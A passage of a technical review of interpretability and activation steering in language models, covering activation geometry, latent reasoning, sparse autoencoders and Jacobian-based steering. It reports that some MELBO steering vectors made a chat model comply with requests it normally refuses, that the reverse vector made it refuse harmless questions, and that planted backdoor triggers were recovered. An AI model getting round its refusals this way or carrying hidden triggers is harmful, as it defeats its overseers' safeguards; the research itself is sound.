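They conclude that the model's uncertainty depends on bends along its own path and is robust to other changes in curvature. But much of this contrast follows from geometry. Moving the latest activation changes only the last angle, and if the movement is small, only the part within the plane of the two latest steps affects that angle. If those steps are equally long, a sideways movement within the plane can turn the last step by 11 degrees. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, a random movement of the same length typically turns it by only 0.3 degrees. The random movement also shifts the activation in all the other dimensions,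 any of which may affect entropy.

For small changes, the full-space correlation equals the planar correlation multiplied by the fraction of the entropy gradient's length that lies in the plane. If the gradient's direction is unrelated to the plane, this fraction is about 0.035, so even a planar correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.02. In a randomly chosen plane, the correlation can be large for a single token, but it's about as likely to be negative as positive, and the average over many tokens is close to zero. King and colleagues reweighted their samples so that all five kinds had similar changes in curvature, but this can't remove the other effects of a full-space change.

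Within the plane, more bending went with more entropy on average. The sign of this correlation is the informative part, because it could have been positive for some tokens and negative for others. Curvature may not be the cause, however, because bending the last step more sharply also brings the activation closer to the one from two tokens earlier, and a model might be less certain when old content mixes with new. The correlation also doesn't measure how much the entropy changed. In Pythia's late layers, the sign reversed and the planar changes also scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens.

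King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models on 100 million tokens with a penalty or a reward for curvature in two middle layers. The straighter models had slightly lower entropy on three datasets, and the more curved ones had higher entropy on two of the three, with little change in how well they predicted text. These results give some support for a causal link between curvature and entropy, but the researchers compared entropy only on sentences where the training had shifted curvature in the intended direction.

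### The same structure at different depths

Curvature had its expected effect only in the middle layers. Haim and McNamee looked for such differences directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is" and edited activations in two ways. An input edit changed the activation at the token for the starting month or the interval by adding the difference between two average activations, such as the average for "June" minus the average for "March". An output edit did the same at the last token, using the averages for two predicted months.

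Input edits worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output edits in the last third. Tasks with days of the week and hours of the clock showed the same pattern. This is probably because attention moves the result to the last position at about this depth. Before that, the last position holds no answer to edit, and afterwards the remaining layers no longer depend on the month token.

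Clusters or axes in the activations don't reveal this change of role, because the activations are clearly structured at every depth. In a thousand Wikipedia passages, for instance, activations tended to spread over more dimensions for ordinary text than for the same text with its words shuffled. To find structure related to prediction, Haim and McNamee compared the distance between two activations with the KL divergence between the corresponding predictions. For tokens near the end of each passage, the angle between activations was unrelated to this divergence in early layers, but in late layers larger angles went with larger divergences. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, had no such stable relationship.

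They predicted that changing an activation's direction but not its length would alter the model's prediction only in late layers. This held for output edits in all three models, whereas changing only the length had almost no effect at any depth. They correctly predicted the effect of an intervention from saved activations and outputs, but the models' design makes part of the result inevitable. These models normalise the last vector before converting it to logits, so at the end of the network only the vector's direction determines the prediction.

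The early-layer results are harder to interpret. Turning the month token's activation towards another month's average direction had little effect there, even though adding the difference between the two months' averages had worked. Early blocks normalise their input too, so the successful edit must have worked mainly by changing the direction. But adding the difference preserves whatever else the activation holds, while the turn replaces its whole direction with an average. The turn's failure is therefore only weak evidence that angles don't matter in early layers.

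### Readable patterns in latent reasoning

Latent reasoning models reason without writing their steps as text. Before answering, they feed the activation from the end of one pass back in as the next input several times, and each of these activations is called a latent thought. Researchers have converted latent thoughts into tokens and found what look like search steps or intermediate results. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether the answers depend on them.

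The experiments used versions of GPT-2 small trained on two tasks, following links in a graph and solving arithmetic word problems. Some were trained with Coconut or CODI, two published methods for training latent reasoning. One control was a "pause" model with fixed learned tokens in place of the latent thoughts and nothing fed back. Another was a variant of Coconut trained with its stages partly mixed up.

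On the graph task, earlier researchers had seen Coconut's thoughts narrow from several candidate nodes to the right one, as in a search. Aswal and colleagues also saw this, with the share of cases where the top candidate was correct rising from 64 to 93 per cent over four thoughts. In the pause model it rose from 65 to 97 per cent, so the pattern does not require feedback. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again, in per cent.

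| Model | Graph | Graph, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut's search-like pattern is clear on the graph task, even though the model can do that task without its thoughts. Removing a component may not reveal its role if a backup takes over, so Aswal and colleagues also corrupted the prompt and restored the original thoughts. This recovered almost none of the original output on the graph task. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts recovered much of the original output in both Coconut and CODI.

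The spread of the thoughts predicted the effect of intervening just as poorly. In the mixed-stage model on the graph task, 99.1 per cent of the variance was between thought steps, and the thoughts formed almost perfectly separate clusters by step. Removing this between-step component had little effect on accuracy. This is a real example of the long thin ellipse from the first section.

Aswal and colleagues had more success with directions taken from gradients. For each thought position, they collected the gradients of the loss over many examples and kept enough of the main directions to cover 95 per cent of the gradients' total squared size. On arithmetic, this left between 36 and 142 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, depending on the model. Removing the part of the thoughts that lay in this subspace lowered accuracy in all the models, but removing the part in a random subspace with the same number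 of dimensions had no effect. For Coconut, this difference came from the direction of the removed part rather than its size, because the gradient subspace contained 37 per cent of a thought's length and a random subspace of that size would contain about 41 per cent.

On the graph task, removing the gradient subspace changed nothing. In Coconut, that subspace contained only 2.6 per cent of a thought's length, so there was little to remove. When Aswal and colleagues amplified the thoughts' components up to a hundredfold, amplifying the component in the gradient subspace changed more answers than amplifying the one in a random subspace, even though the random component was about five times as long. The gradient directions were much like the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, in that the output was sensitive to them but they were barely active in the thoughts.

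Variance and gradients thus led to different conclusions about the same kind of activation, and only gradients depend on the output. In Haim and McNamee's experiment, angles between activations also became a useful guide at the depth where the angles began to track differences in the model's predictions. A shape chosen for its relation to the output is more likely to predict an intervention's effect, though on the graph task, removing the steep directions mattered only if the activations had a component along them.

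In GPT-2, the gradient subspace mostly kept the same orientation from thought to thought on the graph task and turned more on arithmetic, which suggested that a steady subspace indicates thoughts with little influence. In Llama-3.2-1B, steadiness no longer corresponded to influence, although the thoughts were unnecessary on the graph task, as in GPT-2. Both models are small, and Aswal and colleagues trained them separately for each task, so differences between the tasks may partly come from the training.

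### Flatness in the weights

A different approach is to ask how many of a model's weights are involved in computing a direction. The local learning coefficient measures how flat the loss is around the trained weights. It considers all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

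apart from a logarithmic factor, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight, the allowed range of $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/2. For the flatter loss $w^4$ it is 1/4, and for a weight that has no effect it is zero. Ten independent weights with quadratic losses give 5, so the coefficient works as a count of effective parameters.

The feature-targeted version replaces the model's loss with a measure of how much a change to the weights alters the activations' readings along a single direction, after a threshold is applied to those readings. An exploratory experiment on layer 9 of GPT-2 small compared 500 sparse autoencoder directions with 500 random ones. The coefficient averaged about 61 for the autoencoder directions and 22 for the random ones, and the best single cut-off on the coefficient misclassified 4 of the 1,000 directions.

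This separation doesn't show that the coefficient predicts ablation effects. The coefficient describes the layers that compute a reading, whereas an ablation tests what later layers do with it. A direction that depends on many weights could have no effect on the output, while one that takes little computation, such as a direction representing a single input token, could have a large effect. The researchers also compared their measure with ablation effects and with simpler measures. One of the simpler measures separated the two groups about as well, so theirs had no clear advantage despite taking more computation.

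Another version of the coefficient measures the effect of intervening more directly, using the KL divergence of the original model's output after the altered readings are inserted into it. This version distinguished autoencoder directions from random ones less sharply. The random directions were isotropic, a baseline that was too easy to beat in the sensitivity experiments on GPT-2, and the researchers chose the settings of their estimation method by hand. The result suggests only that the measure detects something about autoencoder directions.

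### Dictionary directions that match a feature but never become active

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its dictionary contains a direction close to a known feature. Bal (2026) tested this criterion in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of them. He trained one good autoencoder and one deliberately poor one, and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was at least 0.90. He then presented each feature alone, removed the matched direction from the reconstruction and measured the change in the network's output.

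The good autoencoder recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matched direction never became active in 500 presentations, so removing it changed nothing, although both similarities were above 0.999. The same happened for 3 of the 18 features that the poor autoencoder recovered. The abstract gives the figure as 77 per cent of the features that passed the threshold, but that comes from an earlier run and is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, only one of which Bal identifies as having passed.

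All five failures have the same cause. The toy network stores some features as pairs that point in opposite directions, and one dictionary direction matched both members of a pair. The encoder, the part of the autoencoder that calculates the strengths, never outputs a negative one, so the direction became active for only one of the two features. When Bal applied the direction with a negative strength, the other feature's output rose 143 to 310 times as much as the average change in the remaining outputs.

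The geometry had therefore found directions that control the network's output. The mistake was to infer that the autoencoder would activate the matched direction whenever the feature was present. Checking the sign of the cosine would have ruled out these five matches without any intervention. Among the matches that became active, a higher cosine correlated with a more specific effect, at 0.86 in the good autoencoder and 0.47 in the poor one.

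Bal also tried a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by 16 prompts. Only 7 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and for one of those 7, the matched direction never became active. Seven concepts are far too few to estimate how often this happens. The toy results also come from only one training run per autoencoder.

### Features whose effect changes with the context

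A dictionary direction can be active, meaningful and important without having one typical effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same direction in many prompts and treated the resulting changes in the logits as a cloud of points. They used Gemma-2-2B and three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 directions. Their baseline was the autoencoder's full reconstruction, so that its usual errors would not count as an effect of the removal.

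Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Features involved in copying or in applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

A feature that supports copying should have scattered effects. In the copying task, the model reads a random sequence of words that contains a repeated pattern, and it must output the word that followed the pattern the first time. Removing such a feature might lower the logit for "enlarged" in one prompt and for an unrelated word in the next. These changes point in different directions even though the feature had the same function in both prompts. The feature's direction in the dictionary is also the same in both, so a researcher can't predict from that direction alone which word will lose probability.

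The comparison between the two kinds of feature is less secure than the general finding. Hoang and colleagues found only 4 or 5 features per autoencoder for the copying task, but between 2,828 and 12,900 for the facts about cities. They used a method based on interventions to select the factual features, but began their search for the copying features with those that were active when the model answered correctly. Some of the difference in the two groups' effects could come from how they were selected.

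## Whether sensitivity measurements improve steering

Steering tests these measurements in practice, because we can check whether the model's text changes as intended. If local sensitivity shows which directions later layers use, directions chosen with its help should steer better than directions chosen only from how the activations are distributed.

A researcher can make up for a direction's low sensitivity by taking a longer step along it. Suppose half of a direction's squared length lies in the part of the space that later layers respond to, and half in the part they don't. A small step along this direction has 71 per cent of the effect of an equal step along the responsive part alone, so a step 41 per cent longer has the same effect. A more sensitive direction therefore steers better only if the extra length does damage, or if measuring sensitivity also improves the content of the change.

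### Searching for large effects

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", looks for steering directions without being told which concept to look for. Andrew Mack developed it in 2024 with Alex Turner as his mentor, and described it in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. He adds a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer, at every token, and adjusts it by gradient ascent to change a later layer as much as possible:

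$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=R}\;\sum_i\Big(\sum_t \lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\rVert^p\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later activation at position $t$ of prompt $i$ with the vector added, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without it. Fixing the length at $R$ keeps the search from increasing the change just by making the vector longer. Raising $p$ from 2 to 4 concentrates the change in fewer positions. The search can work with a single prompt. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and Mack also made each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

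Very short vectors did nothing and very long ones produced gibberish, but for most of his examples, some length in between gave fluent text that differed from the usual answer. Random vectors of that length mostly just reworded the answer. We would expect this if activation plateaus exist, and a reader of the post suggested that the right length is just enough to leave the plateau.

When Mack prompted the base version of Qwen-1.8B to answer arithmetic problems directly, it got 11 per cent right. He trained 32 vectors on one of these problems. Seven of them made the model write out its reasoning first, and one of those seven raised accuracy on other problems to 63 per cent. In another experiment, he trained 32 vectors on a dangerous request that Qwen-14B-Chat refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but two made the model comply with such requests more generally. Subtracting one of these two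 made the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to tie one's shoes.

MELBO measures the effect of a finite step. For $p=2$ and $q=1$, the objective near $\theta=0$ is roughly $\theta^\top\big(\sum J^\top J\big)\theta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the added vector to each later activation. Among very short vectors of equal length, the leading eigenvector of that sum therefore maximizes the objective. Mack tried the first few eigenvectors on Qwen-1.8B and reported that they did nothing interesting at any length. This can happen when the response is nonlinear. Suppose a step of length $\alpha$ moves the later layer by $0.5\alpha$ along one direction and by $\alpha^3$ along another. At length 0.1 the first direction has 50 times the effect of the second, but at length 2 the second has 8 times the effect of the first.

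Ayyub and Strand had more success with slopes in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. Their method, Power Steering, uses the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers, which are essentially the eigenvectors Mack tried. They tested it on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risky tendencies in AI. Both MELBO and Power Steering steered the model more strongly than contrastive directions did, and their effects carried over better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on logits for the first token of the answer and did slightly worse on generated text. Power Steering needs only about 15 forward passes per pair of layers.

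The two results may differ because Qwen3-14B is about eight times as large as Mack's model, or because comparing logits detects shifts too small to make the text look different. The methods differ little on generated text, which suggests that, at least in the larger model, the slopes already show most of what MELBO finds.

Other researchers have used MELBO only occasionally. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* reports a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in which several of 128 vectors seemed to correspond to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim included MELBO directions in their test for error correction.

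### Probes confined to sensitive directions

Linear probes are normally trained without using the later layers. Shafran and Geva take those layers into account in what they call causal probes. They compute the pullback Fisher metric $G$, covering the current prediction and up to seven later ones, for activations from text with and without the concept, then average the matrices. They keep the $r$ eigenvectors of the average that have the largest eigenvalues and train the probe as usual, except that they project it onto the span of those eigenvectors after every update.

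An ordinary probe can steer badly, as a small example shows. Suppose that activations have two entries, and that the averages for text with and without a concept differ by 1 in the first entry and 0.1 in the second. Within each group, the variances are 1 and 0.01. The contrastive direction is (1, 0.1). The best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 10), almost entirely along the second entry. It can classify 76 per cent of activations correctly. But if later layers respond mainly to the first entry, steering with this probe mostly changes the entry that matters less to them. Confining the probe to the first entry would fix this but lower its accuracy to 69 per cent. The contrastive direction already points mostly along the first entry.

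Shafran and Geva's results fit this pattern. They compared ordinary probes with causal probes that used 128 eigenvectors, on the same models and concepts as in their other experiments.

| Model | Median gain in steering score over ordinary probes |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Median concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The gains were largest in early and middle layers. But causal probes often did about as well as contrastive directions, which need no Jacobian and have 26 per cent more capacity than ordinary probes, so someone who already steers with a contrastive direction would gain little from a causal probe.

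Shafran and Geva also compared causal probes with a trained steering method called ReFT-r1, but not with probes confined to the 128 directions along which activations vary most. In the two-entry example, that restriction would rule out the second entry just as well. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from sensitivity and how much from keeping the probe away from directions in which activations barely vary.

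The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. Another language model rated each text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. Shafran and Geva halved these ratings and took their harmonic mean, which is zero if either rating is zero, so fluent text without the concept scores the same as gibberish. They chose the steering strength separately for each method, using other prompts, so a probe with low capacity could use a longer step. This makes the gains more meaningful, because a difference in capacity alone wouldn't produce them if the response were linear.

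The percentages can exaggerate the differences between models. A rise from 0.10 to 0.218 is a gain of 118 per cent, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.468 is a gain of only 17 per cent, but the gains in points are 0.118 and 0.068. Most of the improvement came from higher concept ratings, and fluency changed little. The two ratings can also move in opposite directions. When Shafran and Geva steered Gemma only at the positions with the highest predicted effect, instead of at random positions, its concept score doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 but its fluency fell from 0.91 to 0.88. A scoring rule that put more weight on fluency would show a smaller gain.

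### The least disturbance for a given change

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use the same matrix $G$ to limit side effects. They look for the step $\delta$ that changes a concept by a chosen amount $\rho$ and moves the rest of the prediction as little as possible:

$$\min_\delta\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad q^\top\delta=\rho$$

The vector $q$ is the gradient of a concept score, which they read from the last layer along the average difference between pairs of tokens such as "runs" and "run". The solution is

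$$\delta^\star=\frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{\dagger}q}\;G^{\dagger}q$$

where $G^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $G$ along every direction where it isn't zero. Suppose $G$ has the values 4 and 1 on its diagonal and $q=(1,1)$. To change the concept score by 1, a step straight along the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), with a predicted KL divergence of 0.625. The FishBack step is (0.2, 0.8). It is longer, but its predicted KL divergence is only 0.4.

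This solution shifts the step away from the steepest directions because FishBack aims to avoid changing the output in unwanted ways. A causal probe is confined to the steepest directions because its goal is to exclude directions that have little effect on the output. Sensitivity alone can't separate wanted from unwanted changes, so FishBack also needs $q$, which describes the content of the change.

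Within the quadratic approximation, a FishBack step never changes the model's output distribution more than a gradient step with the same effect on the concept. The experiments test whether this still holds for larger steps, and whether FishBack also causes less change among tokens unrelated to the concept. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B towards three verb forms, such as "runs", "running" and "ran". They adjusted every method until the target forms had the same share of the probability assigned to the verb forms being compared, then measured the KL divergence among all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's KL divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack.

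| Alternative | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive direction (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probe-based steering (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Trained intervention (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Affine map (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Gradient $q$, without $G$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

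The last row is the most useful for judging sensitivity because that version recomputes the gradient the same way and omits only the correction from $G$. The correction reduced side effects in all three models. It didn't help every time, and the contrastive direction had smaller side effects than FishBack in about three cases in ten.

The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through the layers, the advantage almost disappeared, with only 1 of 18 comparisons statistically significant in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen. Wang and colleagues point out that $G$ is less uneven at that depth, which leaves less to correct. The ratios also include only cases where both methods reached the target. ActAdd reached 13 per cent of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2, so its figure there is based on its more successful runs.

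Wang and colleagues adjust the formula's solution to guarantee progress towards the target, fixing the cosine similarity between the step and the gradient at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models. In the larger models, the formula's own directions had median similarities of 0.68 to 0.87 with the gradient, so the applied steps turned further from the gradient than the formula's would have. The experiments therefore show that a correction based on $G$ helps, but they don't directly test whether the formula's exact step is best.

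The task is also narrow. Wang and colleagues chose contexts where the model's three most probable next tokens were all relevant verb forms, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. In these contexts the concept is highly relevant to the prediction, and steering changes only which form the model picks. The test measures side effects in nearly the same terms that FishBack, unlike the other methods, was designed to minimise. It covers only a single next token, so it can't show whether longer generated text would be more fluent.

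Other methods use Jacobians more directly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats each layer as linear around the current activation and calculates the steering input with control theory. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes computing a frozen Jacobian for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applying it to the token vectors of a new phrase and adding the result to the new phrase's activations. This method steered continuations of "Here is a painting of the" towards the bridge. The result shows that a Jacobian from one context can introduce content from that context into another, but not that it does so better than a contrastive direction.

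### Softmax geometry and curved paths

At the last layer, FishBack's solution reduces to an earlier method from *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). Let $\lambda$ be the last layer's vector and $\bar w$ the average of the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A small step $\Delta\lambda$ moves $\bar w$ by $H\Delta\lambda$, where $H$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the same probabilities. To move $\bar w$ along a concept direction $\beta$, the step must be proportional to $H^{-1}\beta$. Because $H$ changes with the prediction, moving $\bar w$ in a straight line generally requires moving $\lambda$ along a curve.

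Wang and colleagues applied $H$ unchanged at earlier layers, a case Park and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover. In the larger models, the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the plain gradient at early and middle layers, so $H$ corrected very little. Side effects in GPT-2 and Qwen were 1.35 to 3.56 times those of the pullback version. This suggests that the geometry of the softmax helps at earlier layers only after the Jacobian maps it into their coordinates.

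In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steer activations along curved paths. Wang and colleagues describe the method as fitting a curved surface to saved activations, while Shafran and Geva emphasise its use of the Jacobian to map the geometry of the outputs back into activation space. The fitted surface keeps the path near values that real text produces, a constraint that neither MELBO nor FishBack imposes.

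In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use such surfaces, or manifolds, to explain why steering with a single autoencoder direction often fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface. An autoencoder may cover such a manifold with many directions that each describe one small patch. Adding only one of these directions would then push an activation off the manifold instead of along it.

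Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary direction points from the centre to Wednesday. Adding this direction with strength 1 to the Thursday activation turns the activation only halfway to Wednesday and makes it 1.8 times as long. Bringing it within 10 degrees of Wednesday takes a strength of 3.8, which makes it 4.5 times its original length. When the next block normalises the vector, the activation's other components shrink. Rotating the activation along the circle instead would avoid this.

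Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation of earlier failures, but their steering experiment supports only part of it. When they moved activations between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence that the curved structure affects the output. It doesn't show that a curved path is necessary, because a straight line between neighbouring days on the circle is never more than 10 per cent of the radius inside it. Days three apart would be a better test, because the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre.

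### Steerable directions and directions in use

Mack argues for MELBO on the grounds that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must be important, because the effect is evidence that later computations use it. The dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is a counterexample, since a search for large effects would favour it. One commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* was similarly concerned that vectors unlike any real activation may show how a network can be made to work instead of how it works now. Another proposed limiting the search to vectors that are probable under a normal distribution fitted to real activations. That would exclude a unit that never varies, but not guarantee that the model uses the remaining directions.

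Optimising a vector for a particular output would be even weaker evidence because, according to a further comment, gradient descent on a prompt's embeddings can make even randomly initialised networks produce chosen facts. MELBO partly avoids this problem because its objective isn't tied to any particular behaviour.

It is also difficult to treat any one steering direction as the model's own, because so many directions work. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes starting from a MELBO vector and finding more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make a model behave in very similar ways. They can't all work by pointing towards one underlying direction, because the squared cosine similarities between perpendicular vectors and any single direction add up to at most 1. The typical similarity for 800 vectors is therefore at most about 0.035. Random vectors in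 a space of a few thousand dimensions come close to that by chance, yet they rarely steer a model. Either the behaviour has many separate triggers or the vectors produce it through different computations in the later layers.

Mack's experiments with planted behaviours provide the best evidence that MELBO can find behaviours a model already has. He trained versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that one pair of numbers triggered statements about loving cheese and another triggered a repeated hostile phrase. He then trained 100 vectors on an ordinary problem containing neither trigger. In both the base and chat versions, at least one vector brought out each planted behaviour. The search failed to find a subtler behaviour, in which a pair of numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication in its reasoning.

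Even the successes show only that the vector and the trigger lead to the same text. The trigger may work through a different direction. To check, one could measure whether activations on triggered prompts differ from those on ordinary prompts along the MELBO vector, then remove that difference and see whether the model still writes that it loves cheese.
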